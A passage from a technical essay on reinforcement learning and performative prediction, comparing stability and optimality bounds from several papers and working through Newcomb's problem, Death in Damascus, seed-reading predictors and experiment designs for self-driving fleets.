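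If the environment responds abruptly, there may be no penalty strong enough to make retraining converge. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* gives medicine and education as fields where this matters, because people there often act on whether a prediction passes a threshold. For example, suppose Death always goes to the city where the agent is more likely to be, and to Damascus in a tie. For λ of at least 10, penalized retraining alternates forever between policies that stay with probability 1/2 + 5/λ and 1/2 − 5/λ.

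The penalty still helps because it shrinks the swings. At λ = 100 the two probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45, and the man earns 4.5 in every round, close to the maximum of 5. Deploying one of these two policies at random would also be close to stable, because each city would be dangerous half the time and no rival policy could average more than 5.

### The guaranteed distance from stability

The loop converges to a policy that is stable for the penalized objective, but the developer presumably cares only about the rewards. Theorem 4 of Mandal and colleagues bounds how much more reward another policy could get in the environment that the stable policy induces.

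The proof is short. Call the limiting policy π_λ. In its own environment, it does at least as well as any rival once the penalty counts. The penalty is never negative and never exceeds λ/(2(1 − γ)²), because the entries of an occupancy measure add up to 1/(1 − γ). Removing it can therefore put a rival ahead by at most that amount. With λ at the threshold of Theorem 1, this gives

V(π; π_λ) − V(π_λ; π_λ) ≤ 6S^(3/2)(2ε_r + 5Sε_p)/(1 − γ)^6

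for every policy π.

In Newcomb's problem the right-hand side is 120. The true shortfall at λ = 240 is about 2.45, which is what the agent would gain by always taking both boxes while the prediction stayed fixed. No payoff exceeds 15, so a bound of 120 is uninformative. Scaling the payoffs down so that none exceeds 1 would shrink the bound by the same factor and leave it just as uninformative.

The bound becomes informative when the response is weak and the horizon short. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can earn more than 1/(1 − γ), so the bound has to be below that to exclude anything. These are the largest sensitivities for which it is, if only the rewards respond:

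| States | γ | Largest useful ε_r |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.083 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.00008 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.00000003 |

In the last row, no switch between policies could change the rewards by as much as a millionth. An engineer could safely ignore a response that small and use ordinary reinforcement learning.

The proof is more useful to a developer than the theorem, because it shows that the bound λ/(2(1 − γ)²) holds for any penalty at which retraining has settled, including penalties far below the threshold. In asymmetric Death in Damascus with λ = 10, the bound on the shortfall is 5. The actual shortfall is 0.61, so the bound is loose, but it is still smaller than the largest payoff.

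### The guaranteed distance from the optimum

Theorem 5 compares π_λ with the performatively optimal policy for the unpenalized rewards. Let ε be the larger of ε_r and ε_p. For a suitable λ, the shortfall is at most a constant times the larger of

S^(5/3) A^(1/3) ε^(2/3) / (1 − γ)^(14/3) and εS/(1 − γ)^4.

The proof adds two sources of error. The first is the gap between the regularized stable policy and the regularized optimum, whose bound falls as 1/λ². The second is the distortion caused by the penalty, which the proof again bounds by λ/(2(1 − γ)²). Choosing λ to minimize the sum of these bounds gives the exponent 2/3. The Newcomb table shows the same pattern. As λ grows, the regularized stable policy and the regularized optimum approach each other, but the regularized optimum moves away from one-boxing.

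Because the exponent is 2/3, making the bound ten times smaller requires a sensitivity about 32 times smaller. With ten states, four actions and a hidden constant of 1, the bound is informative when ε is below about 0.0016 at γ = 0, and below about 5 × 10⁻⁹ at γ = 0.9.

The bound is again uninformative for Newcomb's problem. The proof needs λ to be at least 4ε_r = 40, so the penalty term alone adds at least 20 to the bound, twice what any policy can earn. The proof also has a gap. When the response is strong, it sets λ to the smallest value allowed, 2(2ε_r + 9Sε_p/(1 − γ)²), which is always below the threshold of Theorem 1, so nothing in the paper guarantees that retraining converges. The gap disappears for weak responses, because the proof chooses a λ that shrinks more slowly than the threshold as the response weakens.

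Mandal and colleagues think that more careful analysis could improve both bounds. One improvement comes from splitting the shortfall into two parts, using the identity behind Basu and colleagues' performance difference lemma. The first part is what the optimal policy would gain over π_λ in the environment that π_λ induces, and Theorem 4 bounds it. The second is what the optimal policy gains from acting in its own environment instead, and it grows at most in proportion to the sensitivities. The shortfall therefore shrinks in proportion to ε, which is faster than ε^(2/3) for very weak responses, though the dependence on the horizon is worse. Mandal and Radanović's bound on the shortfall also becomes proportional to the sensitivities when they are small. In Newcomb's problem, that bound is about 130, ignoring constants.

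The same split also limits the gap when there is no penalty. For an exactly stable policy, the first part is never positive, so the gap is at most what the optimal policy gains from acting in its own environment. In Newcomb's problem, that gain is 10 and the gap is 5. In symmetric Death in Damascus, there is no gap. Chen and Huang's abstract refers to a "provably positive constant gap" between stable and optimal policies, but the example they rely on proves only that such a gap can exist.

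### When retraining converges to the worst model

For performative prediction, Perdomo and colleagues prove a more hopeful bound. Stable and optimal models lie within 2Lε/c of each other, where c is the curvature of the loss, ε is the sensitivity of the data to the model, and L bounds how fast the loss changes with the data. A regularization penalty increases c, which tightens the bound.

Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, show how little this can guarantee. In a one-dimensional version of their example, a model is a number θ between −10 and 10, the data point it induces is z = εθ, and the loss is −θz + (c/2)θ². Take ε = 0.75 and c = 1. The model that minimizes loss on the data induced by θ is 0.75θ, so retraining from 10 gives 7.5, then 5.6, and converges to 0. But a deployed model's loss on the data it induces is −0.25θ², which rises with each retraining, from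 −25 to −14.1 to −7.9 and on towards 0, the highest loss any deployed model can have.

Here L is 10, so the distance bound is 15, although no model is further than 10 from zero. In this example retraining converges whenever ε is below c, but the stable model is the best one only when ε is below c/2. Between c/2 and c, retraining settles on a worse model, and Miller and colleagues can make the resulting loss as large as they like by widening the range of θ.

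Raising c from 1 to 2 changes the objective to 0.25θ², which makes zero the best model. This solves the problem if the extra curvature is part of the loss. If the developer added it as a penalty, the true loss is still −0.25θ² and zero is still the worst model, so the stable model is optimal only for the penalized objective.

*Distributionally Robust Performative Optimization* (2024) has a bound that falls with regularization in the same way. It studies models designed to perform well even if the data differ somewhat from what the developer observed, and this robustness acts like extra curvature ρ. The stable model's excess loss is at most 2ε²L²/(c + ρ). With λ in place of c + ρ, the formula gives 200/λ for the penalized Newcomb's problem. At λ = 240 the bound is 0.83 and the true gap is 0.10, so this bound is far more useful than those from reinforcement learning. But it compares the two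 policies on the regularized objective, so it leaves out the 2.5 that both lose by approaching a coin flip.

*Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation* (2026) calls the distance between the stable and optimal points irreducible and independent of the algorithm. This is correct for a fixed objective, because no algorithm can move either point. A developer can still choose an algorithm that searches for the optimal point rather than the stable one, and can change the distance by changing λ. In Newcomb's problem, the stable and optimal policies' probabilities of one-boxing differ by 5/λ.

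### Settling without a penalty

Smaller steps can prevent overreaction too. For global stability, Mandal uses a rule called Hedge, which multiplies each action's probability by exp(ηq), where q is the action's current value, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Because η is small, the policy changes gradually and retains the effects of earlier rounds. In asymmetric Death in Damascus, with the step size that Mandal's theorem prescribes for 100 rounds, the rule starts at 1/2 and is within 0.01 of the correct 2/3 after 50 rounds. It needs no penalty, so its limit isn't biased towards 1/2.

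If only the rewards respond, a random choice among the policies deployed in T rounds is within

(1/(1 − γ)²)√(ln A/(2T))

of stability. This can be as small as the developer has patience for, however strong or abrupt the response. When transitions respond too, Mandal's guarantee still includes the extra γε_P/(1 − γ)³. For 20 actions, γ = 0.9 and ε_P = 0.1, that extra term is 90, while the gap that Mandal proves unavoidable is about 0.11, and only for learners with at most 83 trajectories.

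In Newcomb's problem, Hedge moves steadily towards two-boxing and a reward of 5, while the heavily penalized policy earns 7.45. Hedge does better by Mandal's standard because it ends up closer to stability, but the developer earns less.

Hamed, Marden and Shamma (2026), in *Learning Empirical Evidence Equilibria under Weak Environmental Coupling*, do without the penalty by assuming that agents have little influence on their shared environment. Each agent sees only partial signals of that environment and treats the frequencies of its signals as fixed, although they depend partly on what all the agents do. In an empirical evidence equilibrium, each agent's strategy is optimal given those frequencies, and the strategies together produce the frequencies. This is close to performative stability, since each agent evaluates alternatives as if the frequencies would stay the same.

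The learning process resembles retraining. The agents keep their strategies until the signal frequencies settle, update their action values once, and switch to the actions with the highest values. Hamed and colleagues prove that this process converges if actions affect the transitions weakly enough and the best action in every situation is strictly better than the others at equilibrium. This gap in value serves the same purpose as a penalty, because a small shift in the frequencies can't change which action is best.

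The largest acceptable shift depends on the horizon. In the paper's numerical example, the first agent has two signals, rewards of magnitude up to 50, and a discount factor of 0.7. Under the paper's bound, an error of 0.01 in its signal frequencies could change its action values by up to 11.

Requiring a strict lead excludes problems like Death in Damascus, where both actions are equally good at equilibrium. Hamed and colleagues have a second theorem for these problems, in which agents choose by softmax and the temperature replaces the penalty. In symmetric Death in Damascus, retraining with softmax replies converges to choosing each action with probability 1/2 at any temperature above 5.

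In the numerical example, the transitions are a mixture of a part that depends on the agents' actions, with weight α, and a part that doesn't. At α = 0.9 both the greedy and the softmax agents converged, but at α = 1 the second agent's strategy cycled under both rules. Hamed and colleagues report that convergence is common well beyond what they can prove. An agent that barely affects its environment loses little by ignoring the effect, but at α = 0.9 the loss could be large, even though the agents converge.

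## What the environment reads and what the learner can test

### Foreseeing the action or reading the policy

A standard learner can end up taking one box in one version of Newcomb's problem and both boxes in another, even when the payoffs are the same. Suppose the predictor predicts each action with accuracy α, whatever the agent's policy. With Bell and colleagues' payoffs, one-boxing earns 10α on average. Two-boxing earns 5 when the predictor is right and 15 when it is wrong, for an average of 15 − 10α. One-boxing is better whenever α is above 0.75.

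If the predictor in Newcomb's problem has access to the agent's actual action, the problem is an ordinary Markov decision process, so a value-based learner that explores enough will find the best policy. If the predictor has access only to the policy's action probabilities, the same learner can settle only on two-boxing.

Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*, ran an early experiment with a predictor of actions. Two oil wells are leaking on the sea floor, and a robot must decide whether to repair one of them. If it repairs the leak, its payoff is −2,000 if its partner repairs the other leak and −4,000 if not. If it leaves the leak, its payoff is −1,000 if its partner repairs the other and −3,000 if not. These are Bell and colleagues' payoffs multiplied by 200, minus 4,000, so the threshold is again 0.75.

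The robot learned by SARSA with 10% exploration, in 50 runs of 10,000 rounds each. It learned to repair the leak when the accuracy was high and to leave it when the accuracy was low. When the accuracy was near 0.75, it chose at random, which barely lowers its reward because the two actions are about equally good there.

Meyer and colleagues conclude that ordinary reinforcement learning finds the action with the highest expected utility, but this depends on how the partner's choice relates to the robot's. They describe p as the chance that the partner repairs, but in their formula they use it as the chance that the partner does the same as the robot. If the partner repaired with probability p whatever the robot did, leaving the leak would cost 1,000 less at every p. When they also ran the problem as a Prisoner's Dilemma, leaving the leak was always better for a robot that counted only its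 own costs.

A learner can't tell from a predictor's accuracy which kind of predictor it faces. Suppose an agent one-boxes with probability 0.9, and a predictor that uses only this probability fills the box with probability 0.9. The predictor is right in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of rounds, well above the threshold. But one-boxing earns 9 on average and two-boxing earns 14, because the box is equally likely to be full whichever the agent chooses.

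A predictor may also do some of each. Let the chance of a full box be

c + βp, plus κ if the agent takes one box this time,

where p is the policy's probability of one-boxing and c is a constant. Then β measures the response to the policy, and κ measures how well the predictor foresees the particular action. In any one environment, one-boxing earns 10κ − 5 more than two-boxing. But each unit of extra probability on one-boxing changes the policy's expected reward by 10(κ + β) − 5.

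A predictor of actions with accuracy α has κ = 2α − 1 and β = 0, so both expressions have the same sign. Bell and colleagues' predictor has κ = 0 and β = 1, so the expressions are −5 and +5. With κ = 0.3 and β = 0.4 they are −2 and +2, and a value-based learner would move towards two-boxing even though the best policy takes one box. This conflict arises whenever κ < 1/2 and κ + β > 1/2.

### Whether the predictor knows the seed

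Programs usually randomize with a pseudo-random number generator, whose output is determined by a starting number called the seed. A predictor with the program and its seed can run the program and see what it will do. Without the seed, the predictor can still run the program once with a seed of its own. If it fills the box when that run takes one box, the box is full with probability p, the program's probability of taking one box, as in Bell and colleagues' version.

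*Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) studies games in which one player can give up some payoff to simulate the other's program. If the program plays rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, knowing its probabilities is useless, but knowing its next move lets the simulating player win every round. Similarly, in Death in Damascus, a man who chooses his city by a coin flip survives half the time if Death knows only his probabilities, but he dies under every policy if Death knows the random seed. In Newcomb's problem, a secret seed removes the correlation between action and prediction from which a learner would have learned to take one box.

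Reading a policy may also not be enough to support cooperation. In Kovařík and colleagues' trust game, Alice can lend money to Bob's robot or walk away with nothing. If the robot cooperates, Alice and Bob each gain $20,000. If it defects, Alice loses $100,000 and Bob gains that amount. Simulating the robot costs Alice $2,000. When simulation reveals the robot's action, the game has an equilibrium in which both do better than if Alice always walked away.

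When simulation reveals only the probabilities, Bob can lower the robot's rate of cooperation to 5/6. Alice then gains nothing on average by trusting the robot, so she can't recover the cost of simulating it, and in equilibrium she walks away. The outcome improves if Alice can also choose to lend on safer but less profitable terms. Bob then has a reason to keep the rate at about 88%, because at a lower rate Alice would switch to the safer terms and he would earn less. If simulation is cheap enough, both gain.

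The timing of the random draw matters too. Bob could build three robots, which always play rock, paper and scissors respectively, and pick one at random before Alice simulates it. Each move is as likely as it is with a robot that mixes evenly, but now Alice learns the move from the chosen robot's probabilities alone.

A developer can use this in Newcomb's problem by flipping a coin each round to choose between "always take one box" and "always take both", then deploying the chosen policy before the predictor reads it. One-boxing then earns 10 and two-boxing earns 5, so even a learner that averages its rewards by action finds that one-boxing is better. If the program instead flips the coin after the prediction, one-boxing earns 5 on average and two-boxing earns 10.

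### Environments that run copies of the agent

An environment can also respond to what an agent would do in a situation the agent isn't in. In *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues define "extended environments", which can run copies of the agent and base rewards on what the copies do. They regard Newcomb-like decision processes as roughly the special case in which a copy's history differs from the agent's only in the latest observation.

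In their Tempting Button example, a quarter of rooms contain a button. Pushing it earns 1 and leaving it alone earns −1. In a room without a button, the agent's action makes no difference. Instead, the environment shows a copy of the agent the same history with a button added, and the agent gets −1 if the copy pushes it and 1 if it doesn't. An agent that pushes buttons with probability y therefore averages

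0.25(2y − 1) + 0.75(1 − 2y) = 0.5 − y.

The best policy never pushes the button, even though pushing it whenever it is present earns 2 more immediately and does not reduce later rewards. Alexander and colleagues ran four standard learning algorithms for 100,000 steps. Q-learning, DQN and A2C averaged between −0.45 and −0.50, close to what always pushing would earn. PPO averaged −0.24, which corresponds to pushing about three quarters of the time.

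Knowing the seed wouldn't help these learners, although it helped in Newcomb's problem. The environment may predict perfectly what the agent would do at a button, but the agent receives the penalty in a room without one. A learner that credits rewards to the actions it took can't connect that penalty to what it would do at a button.

Alexander and colleagues also construct two agents that behave identically in every history they can reach, but one earns a reward of 1 and the other 0. The environment tests a copy of the agent on a history that neither agent would ever produce, so no record of their behaviour could explain the difference. In another example, the agent earns a reward when it acts as a copy with half its learning rate would. The rewards then depend on how the agent learns as well as on its current probabilities, so M(π) is well defined only if π includes the learning rule.

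If we rewind such an environment and let the agent try something else, the result may not match what a fresh copy of the agent would have done, because an agent that remembers the first attempt may act differently in the second.

### Comparing actions or comparing policies

The engineer who varied a car's style from day to day compared two actions under one policy. If careful driving corresponds to two-boxing, the coin-flip experiment gives an average of 10 on careful days and 5 on aggressive ones. If the company instead sends an always-careful fleet to one city and an always-aggressive fleet to another, and waits for drivers to get used to them, the careful fleet earns 5 and the aggressive one 10.

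Running the coin-flip experiment for longer only gives a more precise estimate of the 5-point advantage that careful driving has when other drivers expect a coin flip. Because the randomization is secret, other drivers can't treat the two kinds of day differently. This makes the days comparable, but it also prevents the experiment from showing how other drivers would respond to a different policy.

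Sometimes, though, data from one deployment are enough. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, consider performative predictions such as a bank's estimate of default risk, which determines the borrower's interest rate. They assume that the model affects a person's outcome only through its prediction for that person, so a borrower offered a given rate behaves the same way whichever model made the prediction.

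Even so, the bank may not be able to detect the effect from ordinary logs. If the model is deterministic, borrowers with the same features always get the same prediction, so the bank can't separate the effect of the prediction from the effect of the features. Adding some randomness to the predictions solves this. Coarse predictions can also help, because two nearly identical borrowers may fall on opposite sides of a cutoff and get different rates. In either case the bank has to record its predictions along with the outcomes. It can then estimate how borrowers would fare under a new model before deploying it.

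This works for a predictor of actions, but not for a driver who responds to how cars of this make usually behave. In the notation above, randomizing single actions reveals 10κ − 5 but not β, because estimating β requires changing p.

### The information each method needs

The learning methods differ in how much of the response they have to observe:

| Method | What it must observe | How the response enters |
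|---|---|---|
| Repeated retraining | Rewards and transitions in the current environment | Only through the next round's data |
| Value-based learning | Rewards that follow the actions taken | Mixed into the averages for each action |
| Zeroth-order Frank-Wolfe | Earnings of many slightly different policies, each in its own environment | As part of each policy's earnings |
| Performative policy gradient | Data from the current policy, plus the derivatives of rewards and transitions | Through a model of the response |

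Retraining requires the least of the learner, but even keeping the environment unchanged during trials can be difficult. Mandal's sample-based algorithms estimate action values from trials that begin in a chosen state with a chosen action, then follow the deployed policy. A car company would have to stage these trials on the road without changing what other drivers expect of its cars.

Comparing policies takes much longer if each one needs time to have its effect. Chen and Huang's algorithm evaluates two policies for each direction it tries, so 401 rounds with 1,000 directions each would require 802,000 evaluations. If drivers needed a week to adjust to each policy, running these evaluations one after another would take over 15,000 years. A company could run many at once only if it had many separate populations. A simulator would be faster, but somebody would have to program in the response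 that the tests are supposed to discover.

Small policy changes are also hard to measure. In Newcomb's problem, policies that one-box with probability 0.49 and 0.51 differ by 0.1 in expected reward, while the reward in a single round has a standard deviation of about 5.6. For the difference to be twice its standard error, each policy needs about 25,000 rounds. Policies with probabilities 0.25 and 0.75 need only about 30 rounds each. Larger changes therefore take far fewer rounds to test, but testing them can miss a peak or dip in expected reward between the two policies.

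The performative gradient can make more use of each deployment, but it needs more detailed information. With ten states and four actions, a policy has 30 independent probabilities, and the environment has 40 rewards and 360 independent transition probabilities. Describing how the environment responds to small changes in a single policy therefore takes 30 × 400 = 12,000 derivatives. Without further assumptions, a developer would need at least 30 changed deployments to estimate them, even with no noise. Measuring the slope of the performative value directly also requires changing the policy in 30 directions, but the developer only has to measure each policy's value. A simple model of the response can greatly reduce the work, but the model may be wrong.

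### Delays, jumps and single choices

A test that ends too early can favour the wrong policy. Rank and colleagues give an example in which a fixed share of the population adapts to the current policy each round. Suppose that share is 10%, and an agent that has always taken one box switches to taking both. In round k after the switch it earns

5 + 10 × 0.9^k.

After switching to two-boxing, the learner earns 14 in the first round, 13.1 in the second and about 12.3 in the third. Its reward doesn't fall below the 10 it used to get until the seventh round. If the developer averages all the rounds since the switch, two-boxing still looks better after 13 rounds.

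But the delay also lets a developer see the two effects separately. The initial jump shows the gain from acting differently while expectations are still the same, and the later fall shows the effect of others adapting. If everyone adapted at once, the developer would see only the drop from 10 to 5. A fall over time could also have an outside cause, so the developer needs a comparison group where the policy stays the same.

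Abrupt responses are harder to find. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) points out that a distribution can respond discontinuously when people choose actions. A driver who is almost indifferent between waiting and pulling out may switch after a tiny change in the car's policy. In a large population, drivers would probably switch at different points, smoothing the total response.

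Sampling also smooths a response. Bell and colleagues defend their focus on continuous environments on the grounds that a predictor that estimates the agent's action probabilities by running it will respond continuously to them. But a continuous response can still be too weak to detect by making small changes to the policy. Suppose the agent takes one box with probability p, and a predictor runs it 101 times and fills the box if most runs take one box. At p = 0.5, raising p by 0.01 makes a full box about 8 percentage points more likely. At p = 0.3, the same change has almost no effect on the box, and the slope of the expected reward with respect to p is about −4.99. A developer who tested only policies near 0.3 would conclude that the predictor does not respond to the policy. The best policy has p of about 0.62 and earns about 11.8.

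Someone who faces the predictor only once can't make any of these comparisons. They can look at other people's results, but if all the one-boxers got the million and all the two-boxers got a thousand, those results compare people who probably had different policies. That comparison is useful for choosing a policy before the prediction, but it doesn't show what a committed one-boxer would get by also taking the second box at the last moment. To show that, the results would have to include people who chose at random, in a way the predictor couldn't foresee.

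### An experiment with two levels of randomization

To find out which kind of environment a deployed system faces, a developer could randomize both policies and actions. They would assign different probabilities to separate cities, keep each policy in place until responses settled, and let each car draw its action secretly on every trip. With one-boxing probabilities of 20% and 80%, Newcomb's payoffs would give these averages:

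| Environment | One-boxing, 20% city | Two-boxing, 20% city | One-boxing, 80% city | Two-boxing, 80% city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box full half the time, whatever the agent does | 5 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Predictor foresees 90% of actions | 9 | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| Predictor reads the policy | 2 | 7 | 8 | 13 |

A value-based learner would come to favour whichever action earns more within its city. The developer can test whether the environment responds to the policy by comparing what the same action earns in different cities. When the predictor reads the policy, two-boxing earns more in both cities, but the 80% city earns 9 on average and the 20% city earns 6. The developer must therefore compare the cities' overall averages when choosing a policy.

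The averages in the second row could also come from an environment with no predictor, where one-boxing yields more reward. To check, the developer could have some cars draw their actions at the last moment from a physical source of randomness. If one-boxing loses its advantage in those cars, something in the environment was predicting the cars' usual draws. The result matters if the company plans to change how its cars randomize.

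The cities also have to be separate enough that one fleet's policy has little effect on the other city's predictor. Suppose one fleet always one-boxes, the other always two-boxes, and each faces a predictor that responds half to the local policy and half to the average of the two policies. The box is full 75% of the time in the first city and 25% in the second, so both fleets earn 7.5. The developer would see no difference in earnings, although one-boxing everywhere would earn 10 and two-boxing everywhere would earn 5.

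On real roads, the developer could also disguise some of the self-driving cars in every city as ordinary ones. Jenness and colleagues did the reverse, changing a car's appearance to see whether people treated it differently when it looked self-driving. Disguising the cars would test whether drivers respond because they recognize them. If they do, the reward for a given action should differ between cities only when the car is recognizable.
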